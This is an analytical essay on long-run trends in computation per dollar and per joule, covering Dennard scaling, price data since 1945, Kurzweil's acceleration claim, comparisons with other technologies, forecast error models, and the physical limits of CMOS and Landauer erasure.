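A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because switching charges or discharges a small electrical store. The energy is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the store holds per volt) and V is the voltage. The power is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second.

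Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension of the transistor to 0.7 times its old length. The transistor then takes up about half the area, and its capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value. Dennard's rule is to reduce the voltage by the same factor, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, of its old value.

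The smaller transistor also switches about 1.4 times as fast. It therefore uses half the power and takes up half the area, so each square millimeter of chip gives off as much heat as before. The chip can hold twice as many transistors, each working 1.4 times as fast, with no extra power or cooling.

This worked only as long as the voltage could fall. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. To switch quickly at a lower supply voltage, it needs a lower threshold. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By about 2005 the leakage was so large that designers could no longer reduce the voltage much. The table compares one generation of shrinking under Dennard's rule with one in which the voltage and clock speed stay fixed.

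| Quantity, relative to the previous generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor area | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Switches per second | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.4 |

Under Dennard's rule, each generation of transistors gets 2.9 times as many switches from a joule as the last. With a fixed voltage, it gets only 1.4 times as many. If a generation takes two years, the annual gain drops from about 71 percent to about 20 percent. The annual rates Koomey measured, 56 percent over the whole record and 31 percent after 2000, differ by less. A computer's efficiency never depended on transistors alone, and designers had other ways to save energy.

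Clock speeds rose from 5 MHz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 GHz in 2000 and leveled off in the low gigahertz soon afterward. Even so, heat became the main constraint. In 2004 Intel canceled two processors that would have run too hot. Chipmakers began putting several processor cores on each chip instead, which helps only when software can divide its work. Because power per unit of area still rises with each generation, they also have to leave part of each chip switched off at any moment. Engineers call this part dark silicon.

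### Prices after 2005

Growth in price-performance slowed too. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with separate data for CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) and GPUs (the graphics processors that developers later adopted for AI). They give rates as base-10 logarithms, so a decline they report as 9 percent a year in the cost of computation means a gain of 23 percent a year in computation per dollar.

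After conversion, CPU computation per dollar rose 57 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 23 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. The last figure is an average of four benchmarks. On one of them, which measures the speed of a single floating-point task, the cost of computation rose. Without that benchmark, the gain would be about 9 percent a year. Shortages during the pandemic may also have raised prices, although the slowdown began before them.

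GPUs improved faster, at 39 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, so they leave out the gains from shorter number formats.

The CPU results are the best recent evidence for the test rate of 2 percent a year. For seven years, the most common kind of processor improved about as slowly as calculators had before the war, even though the industry was still spending heavily on research. Computing as a whole slowed less because it moved to a different kind of chip, suited to work that can be split into thousands of parallel pieces.

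### Whether growth is accelerating

Some writers think that even a constant 50 percent a year is too cautious, because the rate has been rising. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of this argument with a chart of how much computation $1,000 has bought since 1900. The chart covers five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so growth at a constant rate would appear as a straight line, but Kurzweil's line curves upward.

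If C is computation per dollar and t is time, steady exponential growth means ln C = a + bt, so the annual gain is constant. Kurzweil's curve is closer to ln C = a + b·e^(ct), a double exponential. Its annual gain grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?* that the information industry had sustained its doubling for a century by finding a way around each barrier, and that progress seemed to be accelerating. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues argued for faster-than-exponential growth in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011). *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of small arms, cites their work as an example of models with such growth. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) presents the opposite view, that the performance of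 individual technologies improves at a constant yearly rate over the long term.

Supporters of acceleration argue that recent data would not show it, because each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it matures. A forecaster who looks at only a few years of GPU prices may be seeing one technology level off just before the next takes over. They therefore think the only trend worth extrapolating is the one across all the technologies.

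Nordhaus's figures fit this account poorly, because the annual gain did not rise steadily from decade to decade. It fell from 57 percent after the war to 24 percent in 1975–1985, even as computers moved from tubes to transistors to microprocessors. It then jumped to 110 percent while computers still used microprocessors. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the last three decades in the data came from improving the microprocessor and a computer architecture that dated from 1946. Gray and Kurzweil were writing near the end of the two fastest periods on record, when growth did look as if it had been accelerating.

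Much of the upward curve comes from a single jump in growth, from close to zero before 1944 to above 50 percent a year immediately afterward. Two straight lines that meet in 1944 describe this well. A smooth curve through the same points has to bend upward to fit both periods, and anyone who extends it assumes that it will keep bending upward.

### Splicing and record-setters

How people assemble such charts can also affect their shape. No task is common to all the machines, so the author has to splice one measure onto another, and small differences between the measures' growth rates compound over time. From 1992 to 2002, computation per dollar rose 86 percent a year on Nordhaus's index and 68 percent a year on WorldBench, a test of everyday office software. The totals differ by a factor of 2.7 after a decade, and at the same rates would differ by a factor of about 22,000 after a century.

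Nordhaus thinks the spliced index probably understates progress, because each benchmark includes only tasks that computers of its day could do. A clerk in 1900 could not have simulated particle physics at any price, so an index based on modern tasks would have fallen even faster.

However, a chart can show a false gain if it changes which product it measures. In late 2005 Dell sold a personal computer for $809 that contained a $218 processor. A chart that follows whole computers up to that year and bare chips afterward would show a nearly fourfold improvement that never happened. Kurzweil's early points are complete machines, and people who update his chart often add a graphics card, which can't run without the rest of a computer.

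A change in the type of chip is harder to account for, because the author has to decide how much of the world's computing each type does. Coyle and Hampton had no data on these shares, so they tried several assumptions. With the same chips and prices, computation per dollar rose by about 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2022 if GPUs grew slowly from 1 percent of use in 2006. It rose by about 21 percent a year if they grew quickly to about half of all use.

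Many long-run studies also keep only the machines that beat all earlier ones. This is a reasonable way to follow the frontier of a technology, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* defines long-term improvement this way. But a line of such records can never go down, and it favors machines whose speed was overestimated or whose price was underestimated. It also tends to rise faster when the data include more machines, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an exceptional one, and there are far more data on computers after 1945 than before.

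A chart of only the record-low costs in Nordhaus's 2001 data would show no progress for 47 years, then a 60-fold gain in seven. The Steiger Millionaire, a Swiss calculator of 1895, could do a million standard calculations for about $4,000 in 1998 dollars. No later machine in the data beat it until the Atanasoff-Berry Computer of 1942, at $1,400. The British codebreaking machine Colossus set the next record in 1943 at $311, compared with about $41,000 for two Bell Labs relay machines of the same year, but it was that cheap only at the narrow job it did. By 1949 the record had fallen to $23.

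### Two forecasts against the outcome

In 2001 Nordhaus projected that, if computing kept improving at the 60 percent a year seen at the time, a machine capable of 10^15 floating-point operations per second would cost about $2,000 by 2025. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card from 2022, has a peak of about 6.6×10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the projection was close on that measure. On 32-bit numbers, reaching 10^15 would take twelve cards, at nearly ten times the projected price. A tenfold shortfall over 24 years means that improvement averaged about 45 percent a year instead of 60. A forecast that assumed steady exponential growth, with no acceleration, therefore came close over about a quarter of a century.

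Kurzweil's curve, extended to 2023, has price-performance doubling about every 0.93 years, which is growth of 111 percent a year and rising. On that curve, price-performance would grow roughly a thousandfold from 2023 to 2030, averaging 168 percent a year. On the slower trends of recent years, it would grow about tenfold, averaging 39 percent a year.

Epoch AI's price data cover the first two and three-quarter years of that period, from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Computation per dollar rose 2.5-fold in that time, as it would at 39 percent a year. At 168 percent a year, it would have risen about 15-fold. That figure is slightly too high for the accelerating curve, which would start below its seven-year average, but even a constant 111 percent a year would have produced nearly an eightfold gain.

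Kurzweil's chart follows the best machines, so the best chip may be a fairer test than the average purchase. In early 2023, chips other than Nvidia's A100 and H100 averaged 1.28 times the H100's 2025 performance per dollar, so the best of them had at least that much. At the end of 2025, the best chip in the series, Google's TPU v6e, had 5.88 times the same H100 figure. The best performance per dollar therefore rose by at most a factor of 4.6, or 74 percent a year, even with Google's chip priced at what Google paid to have it made.

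A new technology could still return computing to the accelerating curve, but computing is already far below it. Computation per dollar would have to quadruple every year from the end of 2025 for the average purchase to reach a thousandfold gain by the start of 2030.

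## How computing compares with other technologies

Computing has improved by about 50 percent a year for eighty years, and hardly any other technology has come close. Most improve by a few percent a year, and some that started fast have slowed. The best argument for a low rate over the next century is that computing will mature as other technologies have, and will then improve at the same pace as they do.

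Smil's column in IEEE Spectrum gives examples of the ordinary pace of improvement outside computing. The fuel economy of new American cars rose from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon between 1973 and 2014, or 2.5 percent a year. Steelmakers cut the energy needed to make a ton of steel from about 50 gigajoules in 1950 to less than 20 in 2010, or about 1.7 percent a year. Smil concludes that innovation outside electronics proceeds at about a tenth of the speed of Moore's law.

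In his column, Smil criticizes people who expect cars and cancer treatments to improve as fast as chips, but he does not predict that chips will slow to the pace of cars. Anyone who uses the column to argue for a low rate of improvement in computing also has to show that fast-improving technologies tend to slow down, which requires longer records.

### Heat, power, transport and light

Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, estimated what British consumers paid for useful heat, mechanical power, travel and light. They divided the price of fuel by the efficiency of the equipment, which leaves out the cost of the equipment itself. The table uses their prices, in the money of 2000. (A lumen is a unit of light output, and an old 100-watt bulb gives about 1,600.)

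| Service | 1750 | 2000 | Improvement | Annual gain | Fastest century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (£ per tonne of coal equivalent) | 1,400 | 130 | 11× | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Power (pence per kilowatt-hour) | 140 | 2.5 | 56× | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Transport (pence per passenger-kilometer) | 15 | 0.10 | 150× | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Light (£ per million lumen-hours) | 13,690 | 1.7 | 8,000× | 3.7% | 5.2% |

These 250 years include the Industrial Revolution and electrification, yet the fastest century for any of the four services averaged only 5.2 percent a year. Fouquet and Pearson warn that figures from before the mid-nineteenth century have considerable margins of error, but a twofold error in a starting price would change a century's average rate by only about 0.7 percentage points.

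Their figures for the efficiency of the equipment show when the gains came.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Steam engines | Heating | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 4.5% | none | 0.4% |
| 1800–1850 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 1850–1900 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 1950–2000 | – | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Steam engines fit the argument for a low rate very well. They turned 0.5 percent of their heat into work in 1750, 4.6 percent in 1800 and 20 percent in 1950, and the yearly gain shrank with each half-century. Steam turbines did somewhat better. According to IEEE Spectrum, the efficiency of turbogenerators rose by about 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century, or 1.8 percent if the comparison ends with the combined-cycle plants of 2000, which add a gas turbine.

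The efficiency of heating, by contrast, rose fastest late in its history. It went from 11 percent in 1800 to 86 percent in 2000, with the fastest gains after 1950, as gas central heating replaced fires. A forecaster in 1950 who expected progress to keep slowing because the technology was old would have been wrong.

Progress in lighting sped up and slowed down more than once because people kept changing how they made light. AIER, an American economics institute, quotes an estimate by Nordhaus that lighting efficiency rose 900-fold between 1800 and 1992, or about 3.6 percent a year. Progress within one kind of lamp was slower. According to Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, an electric filament bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and about 14 in 1990. That works out at 1.6 percent a year. Fouquet's *A historical perspective on energy innovation* (2026) likewise separates transitions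 to new energy sources from improvements in efficiency, and notes that innovation often takes decades.

The British light series also reflects how quickly people adopted each kind of lighting. Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) describes the price as an average over candles, gas and other sources, weighted by how much light each supplied. Part of the gain between 1900 and 1950 therefore came from households switching to a bulb that existed by the 1880s.

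Of these histories, lighting gives the most reason to expect a successor to silicon, because new lighting technologies replaced older ones several times. Even so, the price of light never fell by an average of much more than 5 percent a year over a full century.

### Technologies that improved faster

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from milk and polystyrene to memory chips. The median improvement was about 6 percent a year. Thirteen of the 66 showed no statistically significant improvement, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose.

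Only five of the technologies improved by more than about 13 percent a year, and four of those were hardware. Hard disks improved by 79 percent a year, transistors by 65 percent, DRAM (the main memory in computers) by 57 percent and laser diodes by 43 percent, all converted from logarithmic rates.

The fifth, DNA sequencing, improved faster than any of the others. The cost of reading a genome the size of a human's fell by a factor of more than 20,000 over twelve years, an improvement of about 132 percent a year. A technology outside computing can therefore exceed the 100 percent test rate for more than a decade. The gains were very uneven, though, with yearly changes that varied by about as much as their average.

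Solar cells have a longer record. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That is a 2,330-fold improvement over 57 years, or 14.6 percent a year. The gain has been about 10 percent a year since 1980, so it must have been around 20 percent a year before then. Improvement has slowed, but it is still several times faster than the rate Smil considers normal.

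Some of the slow rates may be too low because statisticians often price the product instead of what it does. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. That is an error of nearly 4 percent a year, larger than most of the rates Smil lists. Farmer and Lafond's data have a similar problem with television sets, which became much better as well as cheaper. The objection doesn't apply to most of Smil's figures, which measure performance directly.

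### Rates for 1,757 kinds of technology

Patents allow a much broader comparison than the cost data available to Farmer and Lafond. For *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted US patents into 1,757 domains, each containing inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles.

Earlier work had measured performance over time in only 30 domains, which contain less than 15 percent of US patents. For the rest, the three researchers predicted each domain's rate of improvement from the average centrality of its patents. Centrality measures how important a patent is in the network of citations between patents.

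MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports the results of the published version. The predicted rates of improvement range from 2 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216 percent, for a type of system that exchanges information over several channels. More than 80 percent of domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. The article gives both 36.5 and 42 percent for integrated circuits, either of which puts them well within the fastest fifth. Most of the domains that improve faster than chips are based on software and algorithms.

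Both test rates therefore fall within the range for present technologies, with 2 percent at the very bottom, but this only weakly supports either as a century average. The 216 percent rate for the fastest domain is predicted rather than measured, and predictions are less reliable for extreme cases than for typical ones. The method also gives each domain a single rate, so it can't show whether fast domains slow with age. And because a domain is tied to one set of scientific principles, a switch from filament bulbs to LEDs would be a move between domains, although for anyone buying light it would be progress in lighting.

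The count of domains is also a poor guide to the odds for computing, because computing has improved by an average of about 50 percent a year for eighty years, faster than most domains on the list. Someone who knew only that computing was a technology should expect less than 25 percent a year.

### Slow progress or little room

Steam engines never had room to improve as much as computers have, because physics limits the fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work. The maximum is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures in kelvins, or about 66 percent for steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C.

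Steam engines were 0.5 percent efficient in 1750, and their efficiency could improve by a factor of about 130, or seven doublings, before reaching its limit. Computation per dollar has doubled about 46 times since ENIAC. At that average pace, steam engines would have reached their limit in about twelve years.

The other energy services had similar limits. A boiler that delivers 86 percent of its fuel's energy as heat has little room to improve. White light can't exceed roughly 300 lumens per watt, because of how the human eye responds to different colors, and British lighting averaged 25 lumens per watt in 2000. So the low rates in these histories partly reflect how little improvement was possible, and the slow rates late in these histories are a guide to computing only once it nears its own limits.

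However, progress can slow well before a technology reaches its limit, as it did with steam. The yearly gain in steam engines' efficiency fell from 4.5 to 1.6 percent after 1800, when they could still have become about 14 times as efficient, because it was hard to build boilers that could hold hotter steam at higher pressure. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that CMOS chips can become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient, which is roughly the room for improvement that steam engines had in 1750. Gains in computing's energy efficiency may therefore slow sooner than its past record suggests.

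Thermodynamics does not limit how far prices can fall, but a single part of the cost can. Farmer and Lafond give the example of electricity from coal. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of the electricity. Even a free power station would cut that cost only by a factor of 2.5, unless it also burned less coal.

Electricity could play the same role in computing. A $25,000 chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about $2,800 of electricity in four years, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free but no more efficient, computation would become about ten times cheaper, and then its cost would stop falling. Over a long period, price-performance can't improve much faster than energy efficiency unless electricity becomes cheaper.

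### How far a trend can be projected

Even if computing had unlimited room, a forecast for a hundred years would still be uncertain. Farmer and Lafond worked out by how much, using a model called a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock whose standard deviation is K:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

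The shocks accumulate, so nothing in the model makes a bad year more likely to be followed by a good one. A forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. The variance of the error in y is then roughly

K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year of the forecast. The second term is larger once the forecast covers more years than the historical record behind it.

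This calculation uses K = 0.24, the value Farmer and Lafond found for transistors. With t = 100 and m = 80, the sum in brackets is 100 + 125 = 225, and its square root is 15. Multiplying by 0.24 gives a standard deviation of 3.6 in natural logarithms, or 1.6 orders of magnitude after dividing by 2.303. A 95 percent range extends about 3.1 orders of magnitude in each direction, so its upper end is more than a million times its lower end.

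The next table gives the size of a one-standard-deviation error for other horizons, and for a forecaster with only ten years of data.

| Years ahead | Error with 80 years of data | Error with 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2× | 2.9× |
| 20 | 3.3× | 6.4× |
| 50 | 8.7× | 64× |
| 100 | 37× | 2,900× |

When Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past data, the average squared error was about twice what the simple version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the standard deviation of the century forecast from 1.6 to 2.1 orders of magnitude, so the 95 percent range extends about 4.2 orders of magnitude above and below the central forecast.

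Even that much uncertainty corresponds to a fairly narrow range of yearly rates, from about 35 to 64 percent around a central rate of 49 percent. Taken literally, the model would rule out both 2 and 100 percent as century averages.

This confidence depends on the drift never changing, and in computing it has changed. With a K of 0.24, a decade's average logarithmic rate should typically differ from the long-run average by about 0.08, or 0.10 with the correction. Across Nordhaus's six periods since 1945, the standard deviation of the rate is about 0.19. Variation that large would require a K of nearly 0.6, which widens the century range to roughly 25 to 77 percent a year. Some of the variation may be measurement error, but six periods are also too few to show every kind of change that could occur in a century.

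Farmer and Lafond didn't intend the model for forecasts a century ahead. Their main tests stop at 20 years, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Beyond 11 years, they found signs that progress was slower than forecast, though they had data on fewer technologies at those horizons. They forecast solar panel prices only 17 years ahead, using 33 years of data, and still gave about a 5 percent chance that prices would not fall.

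The model also sets no upper limit on improvement. Extending the 1750 to 1800 trend in steam engine efficiency by another century gives engines that turn 390 percent of their heat into work by 1900. The actual figure was 15 percent.

### If progress depends on production

The rates so far measure improvement per year. Wright's law instead relates improvement to production experience, with unit cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If x is the total number of units ever made, unit cost is proportional to x^(−b). With b = 0.5, each doubling cuts unit cost by 29 percent.

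When production grows exponentially, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall exponentially with time, as the generalized Moore's law does, so past data can hardly distinguish the two. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a finding that Wright's law gave the best forecasts but that Moore's law was "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

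Over a century they could give very different answers, because spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever. Let s be the growth rate of spending and g the growth rate of computation per dollar, both logarithmic. The amount of computation produced then grows at s + g. Wright's law makes g equal to b(s + g), which rearranges to

g = b × s / (1 − b)

If b is 0.5, hardware improves exactly as fast as spending grows. If spending rose 40 percent a year, hardware would also improve 40 percent a year. Once spending grew only as fast as an economy growing 2 percent a year, the improvement would fall to 2 percent, even if hardware had not reached a physical limit. The result is sensitive to b. If b were 0.7, the same 2 percent growth in spending would improve hardware by nearly 5 percent a year.

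This is probably the most direct way for computing to slow from its present pace to 2 percent a year, but it requires production to cause the progress. Progress can also cause production to grow. British consumption of light was 25,000 times higher in 2000 than in 1800, according to *Seven centuries of energy services*, while its price fell more than 3,000-fold. People surely bought more light partly because it was cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also cite Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved quickly before their production had grown much. If spending grows mainly because chips get better, a slowdown in spending need not slow the chips' improvement to the same degree. AI spending is still rising too quickly for recent data to settle the question.

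## How much room physics leaves

More spending can't push hardware past a physical limit. CMOS chips can become at most roughly 200 times as energy efficient as they are now, which allows an average improvement of 5.4 percent a year over a century. A computer of any design that erases information as it works could become at most perhaps 3 million times as efficient, which allows about 16 percent a year. Both rates are well above the slow test rate of 2 percent and far below the fast one of 100 percent. Reversible computing erases almost no information and has no known limit of this kind, but the leading test chip so far saves only about 30 percent of the energy.

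### Transistors and wires

Each operation in a chip switches some transistors and charges the wires that carry signals between them. To estimate the CMOS limit, Ho and colleagues add the two costs:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here Q is the energy one transistor loses when it switches, and N is the number of switches in an operation. C is the capacitance of a meter of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the supply voltage. N appears twice because each switch has to charge at least one wire. Leakage could add a third term, but in modern transistors it is small enough to ignore.

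Nobody knows how far engineers can push each of these quantities, so the three researchers gave each one a range.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3×10^−20 J | 10^−18 J | Earlier estimates of the least energy for a reliable switch |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 | A bare multiplier at one end, heavy control circuitry at the other |
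| Wire capacitance per meter | 2×10^−11 F | 2×10^−10 F | The worst case is today's value, which has not improved since 2007 |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | About five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Present chips use about 0.7 V |

The best case for switches starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and in a typical chip only a tenth of the transistors switch at any one time, so about 30 would be switching. In theory, the supply voltage could be as low as 0.036 V, but the difference between "on" and "off" would be so slight that correcting the errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

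At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the transistors use 5.2×10^−17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5×10^−17, which together allow about 9×10^15 operations per joule. Better transistors alone could therefore not double the efficiency of such a chip.

To allow for the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value from each range and recalculated the total. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7×10^15 operations per joule. This is lower than the figure from the midpoints because an unfavorable value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the whole operation use a lot of energy.

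That limit is for 4-bit numbers, while the H100's usual figure of 1.4×10^12 FLOP/J is for 16-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy use grows with the square of the number length, as multiplier size does, so they divided their limit by 16 to get 2.9×10^14. The H100's efficiency could therefore improve 207-fold. One standard deviation in the simulation is a factor of five, and they summarize the headroom as 50- to 1,000-fold.

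In yearly terms this range is narrow. Headroom of 50 allows a century average of 4.0 percent, and headroom of 1,000 allows 7.2 percent.

The estimate covers conventional digital chips that keep memory and logic apart and lose the energy stored in each transistor when it switches. It leaves out analog computing, optical connections, carbon nanotube wires and chips that compute inside their memory. Several of these would directly reduce the energy used by wires, so the factor of 200 applies to one technology and isn't a general physical limit.

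### Headroom from the newest chips

Three years of progress since that estimate should have reduced the headroom. The best widely documented chip in late 2026 is Nvidia's Rubin, used in its Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia lists its speed as 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, 1.75×10^16 on 8-bit and 4×10^15 on 16-bit. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the power rating as 2,300 watts, up from the 1,800 Nvidia first announced.

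| Number format | CMOS limit (FLOP/J) | Rubin (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.7×10^15 | 1.5×10^13 | about 310 |
| 8-bit | 1.2×10^15 | 7.6×10^12 | about 150 |
| 16-bit | 2.9×10^14 | 1.7×10^12 | about 170 |

On 16-bit numbers, headroom has fallen only from 207 to about 170. The 4-bit figure is higher because Rubin handles 4-bit numbers only twice as fast as 8-bit ones, whereas the square rule predicts four times. Microsoft's AI chip performs over 10^16 4-bit operations a second within 750 watts, according to the company's *Maia 200*, so its headroom is slightly higher, at most about 350. A round figure of 200 is still reasonable for CMOS.

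Better manufacturing alone would use up this headroom slowly. In June 2026 IBM announced what it calls a sub-1-nanometer process. Such names label generations of technology, not the size of any part. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the new process is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometer process IBM announced in 2021. That is at most 11 percent a year, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 50 years. AI chips have improved faster because designers also changed the number formats and the layout of the circuits.

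### The cost of forgetting a bit

The second limit applies to every technology that erases information, whether it uses transistors, light or magnets. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961, and the argument depends only on the second law of thermodynamics.

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it equals k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. If a computer resets the cell to 0 whatever it held, the cell has only one possible state and its entropy is zero.

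Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature (300 kelvins) takes at least 2.9×10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5×10^20 bits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

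Ordinary logic erases information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which.

Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, even though the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, October 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that operates at an estimated five times the Landauer limit at −269 °C, where the limit is about 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature into a warm room. The total is about 75 joules, which cancels the advantage. Cooling can still reduce other losses, such as resistance in the wires.

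### From erased bits to operations

Converting this into a limit on FLOP/J requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, starts from 8-bit arithmetic. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits. The note raises this to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3×10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3×10^19 FLOP/J. The note puts present chips at about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude for improvement. Using Rubin's 8-bit figure for present chips instead gives 6.6.

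The figure of 10 erasures is optimistic for any circuit like today's. It counts only the information lost over the whole operation, but conventional gates each discard their own inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) defines the number of bits a gate erases as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its possible inputs to its possible outputs. An AND gate has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it erases one bit. The 8-bit version of the multiplier that Ho and colleagues used has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. By this rule it erases about 115 bits per multiplication, which lowers the limit by a factor of about 11.

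Noise lowers it much further. At any temperature above absolute zero, random thermal motion sometimes pushes a bit over the energy barrier that separates 0 from 1. The chance of this at each switch is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless.

Suppose a chip as fast as Rubin uses 300 switches for each 8-bit operation, or about 5×10^18 switches a second. With a barrier of 40 kT, it would make about 20 errors a second. To keep it to one error a year, the barrier would have to be about 60 kT. MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview with a computer engineer then at Sandia National Laboratories, gives a range of 40 to 100 kT, depending on how reliable the machine has to be.

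Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, so a designer might accept more errors to save energy. But the saving would be small, because the error rate rises exponentially as the barrier falls. At 30 kT, half the energy of the reliable design, the same chip would make about half a million errors a second.

If a chip loses all the energy of a 60 kT barrier at every switch, as chips do now, each switch uses 87 times the Landauer minimum. Together with the 115 erasures, this cuts the remaining headroom from 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 3.5, a factor of roughly 3,000, before counting any energy for wires. Gaining the full 6.5 orders would require a machine close to a reversible computer, which erases hardly any bits beyond those the arithmetic requires and recovers nearly all the energy it uses to hold its bits steady.

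### How long the headroom would last

For each estimate, the next table shows the highest average annual improvement possible over a century, and how soon efficiency would reach the limit at three constant annual rates.

| Limit | Headroom | Century average | Years at 2% | Years at 40% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 50 | 4.0% | 198 | 12 | 6 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 200 | 5.4% | 268 | 16 | 8 |
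| CMOS, high estimate | 1,000 | 7.2% | 349 | 21 | 10 |
| Landauer, with noise and present-style logic | 3,000 | 8.3% | 404 | 24 | 12 |
| Landauer, Forethought's estimate | 3 million | 16% | 756 | 44 | 22 |

These limits rule out growth of 100 percent a year for a century for any computer that erases information. That rate requires 100 doublings, and even Forethought's estimate leaves room for fewer than 22. The gap is more than 23 orders of magnitude, too large to close by revising the assumptions. For example, assuming that each operation erases one bit instead of 10 would narrow it by only one order of magnitude.

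Physics does not limit hardware to improving 2 percent a year. That rate produces a sevenfold gain over a century, and even the lowest CMOS estimate allows a fiftyfold gain. Anyone who forecasts 2 percent therefore has to believe that progress will stall for some other reason, such as research getting harder.

At Rahman's trend of 40 percent a year, CMOS would reach the central estimate of its limit around 2042. At 19 percent a year, the rate of improvement from Nvidia's H100 to its B200, it would get there in the late 2050s. Both dates are well within the century, so averaging much more than 5 percent a year over the whole century would require replacing CMOS, or at least changing it beyond what Ho and colleagues considered.

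### A separate ceiling for price

Price-performance has a higher ceiling than energy efficiency, because hardware can also get cheaper. Price-performance would reach its ceiling if hardware, buildings and cooling were all free and electricity were the only cost.

At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2×10^7 joules. At Forethought's limit of 3×10^19 FLOP/J, that much energy is enough for about 2×10^27 FLOP.

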